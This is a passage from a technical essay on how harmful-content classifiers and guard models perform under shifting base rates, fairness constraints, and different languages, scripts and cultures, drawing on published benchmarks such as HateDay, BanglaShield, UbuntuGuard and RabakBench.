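Suppose a model trained on data that was half harmful gives a message a score of 0.8. That score implies odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 that the message is harmful, given prior odds of 1 in the training data. On a platform where 2% of messages are harmful, the prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. The message's odds of being harmful are then 4 × 0.0204, or about 0.082, which is a probability of about 7.5%. On this platform, a message needs an original score above 0.98 to be more likely harmful than harmless. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a half-toxic set, so anyone who reads a Perspective score as a probability on an ordinary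 comment page risks a mistake of this size.

The correction doesn't change the AUC, because it keeps the messages in the same order, but it lets the deployer see what chance of harm a given threshold represents.

The corrected figure depends on the accuracy of both the score and the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the original log odds carries over unchanged to the new ones, although its effect on the probability can grow or shrink. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. If the model above had given the message 0.95 when 0.8 was right, the corrected figure would be 28%, nearly four times too high. A wrong base rate also distorts the result. If 1% of messages are harmful instead of 2%, the correct figure for a score of 0.8 is about 4%. Few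 deployers know their base rate that precisely, so it makes sense to calculate the result for a range of plausible rates.

### When the assumption fails

The correction assumes pure label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) motivates this assumption with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During a flu outbreak, more of the people who cough have flu, but flu still causes the same symptoms. The equivalent online would be the same abusers posting the same sort of abuse twice as often.

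But whatever changes the amount of abuse often changes its form too. A forum that starts vetting new members will probably get rid of people who post slurs before those who know how to stay just inside the rules. Abuse becomes rarer, but what remains is harder to detect, and the correction would account only for the drop in rate.

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree and that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. In a population with less disease, a larger share of the sick people are often near that cut-off. Sensitivity then tends to fall and specificity to rise. They cite a review that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third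 of 23 meta-analyses.

In their invented example, a family doctor wants to use a test for bacterial infection on patients with coughs and sore throats. One report compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the formula gives a precision of 78%. A second report tested the general population and found sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 92%, which gives a precision of 50%. The doctor used the right base rate both times, but the first answer was wrong because the error rates came from people who were unusually easy to tell apart.

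### Tests on ordinary traffic

Many hate-speech test sets have the same weakness as the first report. Researchers needed enough hateful examples to study, so they did not collect posts at random. Measuring the effect requires labeling a large random sample of posts, most of which are harmless.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how common hate speech was in tweets from September 21, 2022. It drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the study used the majority label. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

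The researchers compared models by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet in a list ranked from highest score to lowest. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the base rate. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses.

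Some of this drop comes from how precision is calculated. Academic datasets contain a much larger share of hate than Twitter does, so average precision would fall on random tweets even if a model ranked them just as well. But Perspective's average precision fell from 58.9% to 10.1% in English and only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French, and a low base rate alone does not easily explain that difference.

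Offensive tweets that attack no particular group probably explain part of the rest. They share much of their vocabulary with hate speech, and they were 2.5 times as common as hate in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. On average, they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Models also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate speech to report it. Harmless tweets evidently differ from the harmless messages in the academic sets, so the prior-odds correction would not have predicted these results.

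Political hate, such as "Greens are vermin", was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets in two thirds of the samples, and models often missed it. Models performed better where the targets of hate in academic datasets were similar to those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance was not significantly linked to the amount of labelled data. The correlation is suggestive at best because the study covered only twelve languages and countries.

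A larger study by the same team, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day. Two thirds were chosen at random and the rest in proportion to early likes, replies and shares. The study found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages. This figure is probably lower largely because of how hate speech was defined. This time the annotators followed Twitter's own policy, and the protected groups the study lists do not include political ones.

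The best conventional model for each language had an average precision between 0.02 (Turkish) and 0.31 (French). No threshold gave both high precision and high sensitivity in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, worked from a written definition, with no examples from the dataset. It caught much of the hate, but with very low precision.

The ranking was much better than these figures suggest. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A rough calculation from the averages (half of 0.29%, divided by 3.2%) shows that about 4.5% of the tweets in that top slice were hateful, some fifteen times the rate on the platform. That is far too low for automatic deletion, but human reviewers could reasonably start there. In a simulation that ranked tweets by both score and early engagement, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of engagement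 with English hate speech would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

Both studies cover one day on one platform, and hateful tweets were so rare that the Kenyan sample in HateDay contained only 31 of them. Platforms also have private models and information about users that the researchers could not test. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between collected test sets and random tweets is too large to be explained by sampling error.

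Test sets can also make a classifier look worse than it is. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to make its models fail, and states that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. If a vendor fills the harmless half of a test set with difficult cases, such as jokes about murder, the measured false-positive rate may be higher than the rate on a service where people mostly discuss recipes. So a deployer can't safely assume that the vendor's figures are wrong in a particular direction.

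### Why two groups cannot have everything equal

Base rates also differ between groups on the same service. With the 90% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate used earlier, precision would be 24% at the Indian rate of hateful tweets and 3.5% at the Kenyan rate. A flag on a Kenyan tweet would therefore be much less likely to be correct even though the error rates are equal, and making flags equally reliable would require different error rates for the two countries.

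For example, groups A and B might each send 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful in A and 200 are harmful in B. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 180 |
| **If the false-positive rate is equal** | | |
| False flags | 450 (5%) | 490 (5%) |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |
| **If precision is equal** | | |
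| False flags | 450 (5%) | 90 (0.9%) |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |

In the second case, the classifier flags harmless messages from group A at more than five times the rate it flags harmless messages from group B. Changing the sensitivity in B can't bring its precision to 67%, because with 490 false flags B would need 980 correct ones, and it has only 200 harmful messages.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses this in one equation, which is the precision formula rearranged:

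$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If precision and sensitivity are the same in two groups but the base rate p is not, the false-positive rates must differ. The equation helped explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal precision, the false-positive rates, the false-negative rates or both had to differ.

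A related result applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for harmful cases is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for harmless cases. They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even approximately meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

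A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. Call the average score of harmful messages h and that of harmless messages l. Then

$$p = p\,h + (1-p)\,l, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{l}{1-h}$$

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated in two groups, so that the average score in each group equals its rate of harm. If harmful items have the same average score in both groups, and harmless items do too, then the groups must have the same rate of harm, unless the classifier predicts perfectly by scoring every harmful item 1 and every harmless item 0. For example, average scores of 0.55 for harmful items and 0.05 for harmless items fit a group in which 10% of items are harmful. In a group in which 2% are harmful, the same two values give an overall average score of 6%, three times the true rate of harm.

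### What the person setting the threshold has to choose

Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up. One option is to calibrate the scores for each group and flag messages above the same probability of harm in both. But harmless members of the group with more abuse then get flagged more often, and the platform may treat identical messages differently. Take a message whose wording is 20 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. After the prior-odds correction, it has a 69% chance of being harmful in group A and a 29% chance in group B. With a threshold of 50%, the platform would block it in A and publish it in B.

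The other option is to keep the error rates equal. A harmless message is then equally likely to be blocked in either group, but most of the flags in group B are mistakes. Moderators who review the flags spend time on these mistakes, and if no one reviews them, most of the messages the platform deletes in group B are harmless.

There is a good argument for using the same probability threshold in both groups. Medical researchers weigh the two kinds of error with a measure called net benefit, which Andueza and colleagues recommend for choosing thresholds. It counts each false positive as a fraction of a true positive, and that fraction sets the probability at which acting is worthwhile. A deployer who would accept nine wrongful blocks to stop one threat should block when the probability of a threat reaches 10%. If each kind of error does the same harm in both groups, the threshold should be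 the same too. The argument is weaker if a wrongful block does more harm to one group, for instance because its members have few other places to talk.

The consequences of a flag also matter. Chouldechova analyses cases in which a high score brings a harsher penalty, and notes that some risk scores are meant to direct help to people instead. If a flag only makes a chatbot show a helpline number, a false positive does little harm, and equal sensitivity is probably the more important goal.

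Equal calibration alone does not make a system fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which loan applicants' default rates differ between postal districts but not between races within a district. A lender that scored applicants by district alone could produce calibrated scores for both black and white applicants and still reject many reliable black borrowers who live in high-default districts. Similarly, a platform that scored messages mainly by the channel they appear in could produce calibrated scores and still flag many harmless messages in channels with high rates of harm.

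These trade-offs also take the base rates as given, but a platform knows them only through its annotators' labels. If annotators mistake group A's harmless messages for harmful ones, the group's recorded base rate will be too high. Applying the prior-odds correction by group would then raise group A's scores even further.

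## Why detection weakens in other languages and scripts

When only the base rate changes, a classifier still ranks messages as well as before, and a deployer can correct its scores. A change of language or script usually makes the ranking worse too, and adjusting scores or thresholds cannot fix that. The problem starts with the model's pretraining text, and the way people type can add to it.

### From pretraining text to word fragments

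Most current classifiers start as language models. A developer first trains the model on a huge amount of general text (pretraining), which gives it its knowledge of each language, and then on a much smaller set of messages labelled safe or harmful. The general text contains far more English than Hausa or Sinhala, so when safety training begins, the model interprets Hausa much less accurately than English. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in five subjects and found that average accuracy was 30 percentage points lower in African languages than in English.

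The imbalance also affects how the model processes individual words. A tokeniser cuts text into pieces (tokens) from a fixed vocabulary, and most of that vocabulary goes to languages with plenty of text. Common English words are usually a single token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) measured a tokeniser that averaged 2.1 tokens per Hindi word, 3.1 per Bengali word and 5.0 per Malayalam word. If an insult is split into five fragments that also occur in harmless words, the model has to identify the word before it can classify the sentence.

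It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the fragmentation itself. *The Token Tax* fitted 50 regressions, one for each pairing of model and subject. Accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50, and the link was statistically significant in 24. But languages that split into more tokens also tend to have less training text, and the regressions can't fully separate the two effects. They also cover general accuracy rather than safety behaviour. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothesis, that fragmentation weakens safety behaviour too.

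Bangla (Bengali) provides some evidence that fragmentation is not the only cause. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B used 1.25 tokens per character for Bangla script and 0.40 for the same language in Latin letters. Models still did worse on the Latin-letter text, apparently because they had rarely seen the spellings.

Some fragmentation comes from a software fault. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a preliminary tokenisation step that breaks up words in scripts where vowels are marks attached to consonants, including many South Asian scripts. The step also breaks up Arabic and Hebrew words that carry vowel marks, but leaves Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text intact. A team may mistake this fault for a shortage of data and spend its budget on collecting more text instead of fixing the tokeniser.

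### Safety labels that start in English

The labelled messages are even less balanced than the general text. Sabadin and colleagues note that developers now advertise guard models as covering 17 or even 119 languages, but that much of the non-English training data is machine-translated from English safety data. A translated threat is still the kind an English speaker would make, without the insults, slang or spelling that people in Karachi or Nairobi use.

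The usual tests also rely on translation. Many developers of multilingual guard models use PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 items in 17 languages. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), it consists of human-checked machine translations of an English set, plus some naturally occurring conversations. A model trained on translations can do well on such a test and still fail on messages people write in their own language.

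Even translated tests show gaps. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that a guard model can score well in English and much worse in other languages because it never had to separate safe from harmful text in those languages. Its successor, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), missed 22.2% of harmful chatbot replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English. Across all 17 languages it missed 360 of roughly 4,800, or about 7.5%, so a deployer in India who relied on the overall figure might get about three times as many misses as expected.

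Even widely spoken languages can receive little attention. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from the main research workshop on online abuse between 2017 and 2025. They found none about Bengali or Urdu, which has 246 million speakers.

They also asked five general-purpose language models to classify posts in Urdu script and the same posts in English translation. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of all posts got a hateful or offensive label in English but a normal label in Urdu. This comparison doesn't show which label was right, and the translation system affected the result. In a smaller check on three of the models, using one alternative translation system raised the share of changed labels from 10–14% to 19–25%.

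### What carries over between related languages

A multilingual model can still apply some of what it learned from labelled examples in English or Hindi to a language with no labelled examples. During pretraining, it learns to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, particularly when the languages share vocabulary, grammar or a script. If it then learns to classify threats in one language as harmful, it may recognise a threat in a related language because the two have similar representations.

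Bansal and Mishra (2025), who work at the safety-classifier company Repello AI, built a classifier around this idea in *CREST*. They passed translations of the same prompts through the pretrained model XLM-R, averaged its internal representations for each of 100 languages, and grouped the languages into eight clusters by the similarity of those averages. They picked one or two data-rich languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and trained the classifier on a labelled English dataset machine-translated into those languages.

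To see how much the clusters mattered, they trained separate versions on Hindi, Chinese or both, and tested each on six languages from either cluster. The scores are average F1 on six translated benchmarks.

| Training language | Indic cluster | East and Southeast Asian cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training within the cluster raised scores by 3.6 points for the Indic languages and by less than a point for the others. The choice of training language within a cluster made a bigger difference. Across 15 Indic languages, a version trained on Hindi scored 85.6, one trained on Kannada scored 84.8, and one trained on Sindhi, which has the least data of the three, scored 78.0. On Sindhi text, training on Hindi worked about as well as training on Sindhi (86.1 and 85.6).

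The full classifier scored 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven low-resource languages that it had no labels for. Icelandic scored lowest even though it uses Latin letters. Bansal and Mishra blame its complicated word forms, which split into many tokens.

In these results, transfer almost closes the gap, but the non-English tests were machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of naturally collected examples that reflect local norms, the same classifier's F1 was 56.8, and a smaller version's was 69.4. That benchmark also requires different judgements, so the drop can't be due to translation alone. Still, the low-resource scores above are probably too optimistic for messages that people wrote themselves.

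### The same language in Latin letters

People often type a language in a script other than its official one. A Hindi speaker may write "aap kaise hain" (how are you?) in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of WhatsApp messages from patients in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised in this way. Romanised words have no fixed spelling, and *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) notes the lack of a large, well-organised collection of the spellings people use. A model may therefore recognise a word in Devanagari but fail to recognise several of its common romanised spellings.

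In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect while keeping the content the same. They took 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, and made two more versions of each, one in Latin letters and one with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each of three guard models missed.

| Guard model | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
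|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| PolyGuard | 33% | 35% | 60% |
| IndicGuard | 30% | 32% | 63% |

Writing the Bangla prompts in Latin letters roughly doubled how often the two better models missed unsafe ones, while mixing in other languages made little difference. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on the romanised prompts, but it had missed more than half of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script. Software produced the romanised and mixed versions, and nobody checked them by hand, so the gaps between versions could be larger or smaller with real messages.

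Kabir and colleagues then trained their own classifier to sort prompts into four levels of harm and measured its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels. A version trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 on that script and 39.4 on Latin letters. One trained only on Latin letters scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. Training on all three forms gave at least 84.4 on each, which suggests that the right training data can fix much of this problem.

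The finished classifier missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but 576 of the 698 safe prompts in the test were product complaints inserted into templates, which a classifier can easily learn to recognise. This makes the low miss rate less impressive, and the test doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag ordinary conversation.

Unfamiliar writing can also lead classifiers to flag harmless text. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a filter for six forms of Bangla, including regional dialects and misspelled text. The filter caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts, but its main remaining problem was blocking harmless prompts written in dialect or with irregular spelling.

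*Script Gap* (2025) found a similar problem in medicine. It tested five language models on sorting health messages in Indian languages, with identical content in native script and in Latin letters. The models' weighted F1 scores were 5.4 points lower on average for Latin letters. On real patients' messages, the losses varied much more by language and often exceeded 15 points for Nepali.

### Five systems in eleven languages

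All the miss rates so far depend on a threshold, so they could reflect poor ranking or just a threshold that doesn't suit the language. In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues published a test that helps separate the two. They disclose that two of them founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and that the third advises it. They argue that classifiers should judge what a message does instead of the words it contains, an approach the company uses. They tested no Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the results for every test case so others can check the numbers.

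They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose test cases native-speaking experts wrote or checked. In each language they chose two sets:

- Between 882 and 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as sentences that quote a hateful remark to condemn it.
- Between 138 and 145 hateful sentences without slurs, profanity or explicit insults (implicit hate).

The five systems were a keyword list, an open toxicity scorer and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. To save time, the guard models were run on a sample of at least 418 harmless sentences in most languages. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed.

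| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity scorer | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
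| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

No system got both error rates below 20% in any of the eleven languages. The test sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates on ordinary messages would be lower. The differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

The next table shows how well each system separated implicit hate from the harmless sentences. It gives AUC for the four learned systems, and balanced accuracy for the keyword list and the native-speaker annotators because both made only yes-or-no decisions.

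| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity scorer | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
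| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The system did reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the officially harmless sentences hateful, so the guard models were matching a low standard. The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck includes only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label.

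#### One threshold, different errors

The toxicity scorer's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it flagged fewer harmless sentences in French than in Portuguese (42% compared with 58%) but missed more than twice as much implicit hate (54% compared with 25%). Setting a separate threshold for each language could make these errors more even, but the scorer would still be poor because its ranking was only slightly better than guessing (AUC of 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese).

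The keyword list had a similar pattern for a simpler reason. It flagged the largest number of harmless sentences in languages where it had the most matching words, and it protected almost nobody where it had few. Its Hindi entries were in Devanagari and the Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, so none of them matched.

#### Where larger models helped

In nine of the eleven languages, the larger guard models averaged an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the large Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

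PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi, so a language's presence on a vendor's list is weak evidence of how well the model ranks messages in it. Given the Bangla results, the change of script plausibly explains the Hindi result. Sabadin and colleagues don't explain the Arabic result, though annotators could tell most of the Arabic sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86.

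#### Both errors in Arabic

PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate in Arabic. Its miss rate was higher in romanised Hindi (40%) but at most 5.7% in every other language. Sabadin and colleagues present this as one system both silencing Arabic speakers and failing to protect them.

PolyGuard clearly missed more hate in Arabic than in most other languages, but it may not have flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic. It flagged between 57% and 69% of harmless sentences in every language, a spread no larger than chance would produce with this number of test cases. The spread in missed hate was larger than chance would produce, whether or not Hindi is included.

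Reporting only one type of error can mislead. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, so a report on false positives alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. But the models also missed 40% to 77% of the implicit hate written in it.

The test has other limits. It covers one kind of harm, with only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate in each language, and none of the eleven languages is truly low-resource. The sentences are not exact translations across languages, so some languages may have harder cases. The three guard models were built to check chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech.

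### Conversations and rules in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten languages that have much less data, including Swahili, Hausa, Ewe and Zulu. The test began with English questions from a project with 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should answer in that local context. Other language models then wrote two conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into the African languages, and the researchers discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test items.

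They asked 15 models to find the violations under three conditions: with everything in English, with only the conversation in an African language, and with both the conversation and the rules in an African language. The table shows the F1 scores for eight of the models.

| Model | All English | African conversation, English rules | All African |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
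| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The three models with the best English scores in the table lost between 12 and 15 points when the conversation was in another language. All three lost more when the policy was also in another language, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 81.5 to 52.0. A deployer in Lagos whose guard model accepts a custom policy may therefore get better results by writing the policy in English, even if the users write in Yoruba.

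PolyGuard did slightly better in the African languages than in English, but its scores were low throughout. Each question produced one violating and one non-violating conversation, so about half of the conversations should be violations. A model that flagged every conversation would therefore have an F1 of about 67, higher than PolyGuard's score under any condition.

Average error rates also differed between the African languages. With everything translated, they were 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The last two figures are rough because only 74 Luganda and 39 Nyanja items passed the translation check. Native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages, so translation errors may account for some of the drop in performance in every language.

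### Singapore's mixed vernaculars

Many people in Singapore speak Singlish, an English-based creole that mixes in words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan et al., 2025) introduces RabakBench, a benchmark built from 1,341 Singlish texts. Some came from local web forums, some were forum comments reworded as chatbot requests, and language models generated others to find mistakes in five existing filters. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote, after a comparison with six human experts on 50 examples. Another model translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples from local translators to help it keep the original tone and offensiveness.

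They then tested 13 filters. The table gives the F1 scores of six.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

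Three of these filters caught almost nothing in Tamil, which a deployer might mistake for a lack of harmful messages from Tamil users. But Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil, and Qwen3Guard did better in all three translated languages than in Singlish, so the gap depends on the model as well as the language.

F1 is a poor guide to over-flagging here. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would score 86.7, higher than any filter in the table. The very low scores are good evidence of missed harm, but the high ones don't show that a filter leaves harmless Singlish alone. Chua and colleagues report that most of the filters treated "Jump down MRT track", a common way to express frustration that refers to Singapore's metro, as a serious sign of self-harm.

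Chua and colleagues looked for texts that fooled five particular filters, including AWS's, so their benchmark is probably harder for those filters than ordinary Singlish.

### Chatbots that were less safe in English

The best evidence that safety does not always decline outside English comes from chatbots. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots 315 prompts, nearly all harmful requests, in each of ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, mostly the same models at several randomness settings, and collected ten answers to every prompt. Twenty-two of the configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English.

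The 22 configurations include all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude, but they represent only about six or seven different models, since most models appear at four settings. Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

The result does not seem to depend on one set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a second set and 53 configurations. Again, 22 did worst in English, although this time they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. The researchers also checked whether Grok's safe answers in other languages were failures to understand the question. Only 2.2% were, and removing them hardly changed the result.

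Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Such errors can still make individual prompts look much safer or more dangerous than they are.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise, points to a smaller gap than the classifier tests do. Safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and the difference varied with the type of harm.

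However, both studies measure how a chatbot answers, not whether a classifier flags a message. To give a harmful answer, a chatbot has to understand the request, comply with it and write something useful. Weak Bengali can make it fail at any of these steps and so appear safer, while the same weakness makes a classifier miss harmful messages.

Kabir and colleagues saw this in Command A+, which they used as both a classifier and a chatbot. When they changed unsafe Bangla prompts from Bangla script to Latin letters, the share that the model labelled safe rose from 49% to 88%. But as a chatbot, it complied with only 18% of the more serious harmful requests in Latin letters, down from 32% in Bangla script. Its answers to merely offensive prompts, which deserved a helpful reply, also got much worse, and Kabir and colleagues suspect that it didn't understand the text. A company that tested only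 the chatbot's refusals could conclude that romanised Bangla was safer, and then use the same model as a filter that misses 88% of unsafe romanised prompts.

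## When cultures disagree about what counts as harmful

A classifier that processed every language equally well would still make mistakes abroad, because it learned what counts as harmful from labels assigned by people in particular places.

### How a label fixes one community's judgement

To label training data, someone first writes a policy that defines harm. Annotators then decide whether each message meets the definition. When they disagree, a vote decides the label, and the classifier learns only from that final label.

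A safety policy can omit a harm that some cultures recognize. Meta's fourteen categories for Llama Guard 3 include defamation, hate and violent crime, but not breaking a religious or social taboo. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia, starts from Meta's categories and adds a rule that text must be appropriate to the traditions and regulations of the country concerned.

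Annotators rely on their own knowledge when they apply a policy. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in five English-speaking countries to label the same posts. One post used an Australian slur for Aboriginal people. The Australian, British and South African groups labelled it hateful, but the American and Singaporean groups did not. A company that hired only American annotators could have trained its classifier to let the slur through.

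Majority voting hides disagreement. With five annotators, a three-to-two vote gives the same label as a unanimous one. If one of the five belongs to the group under attack, that person's vote changes the label only when the other four are evenly split.

A classifier can fail in a new country because it lacks local knowledge, such as the meaning of a slur. It can also interpret a message correctly but label it by a standard of harm that people there don't share, which is concept shift. More local data can supply the missing knowledge, but when people's judgements differ, someone has to decide whose judgement the classifier should follow.

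### What classifiers miss about Southeast Asia

Tasawong and colleagues tested 11 guard models, nine general-purpose language models and four commercial moderation services. Their benchmark covers seven countries, and every prompt exists in English and in a local language: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai or Vietnamese. It has three parts:

- General prompts from existing English safety tests, machine-translated and then edited by speakers of each language.
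- Prompts about local topics, such as festivals and public figures. Native speakers wrote a safe one and a harmful one on each subject.
- Prompts about taboos. The researchers listed things people should not do in each country, then generated requests for instructions or for articles encouraging them. Four annotators labelled each request safe, sensitive or harmful.

The main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as the average precision used for hateful tweets earlier.

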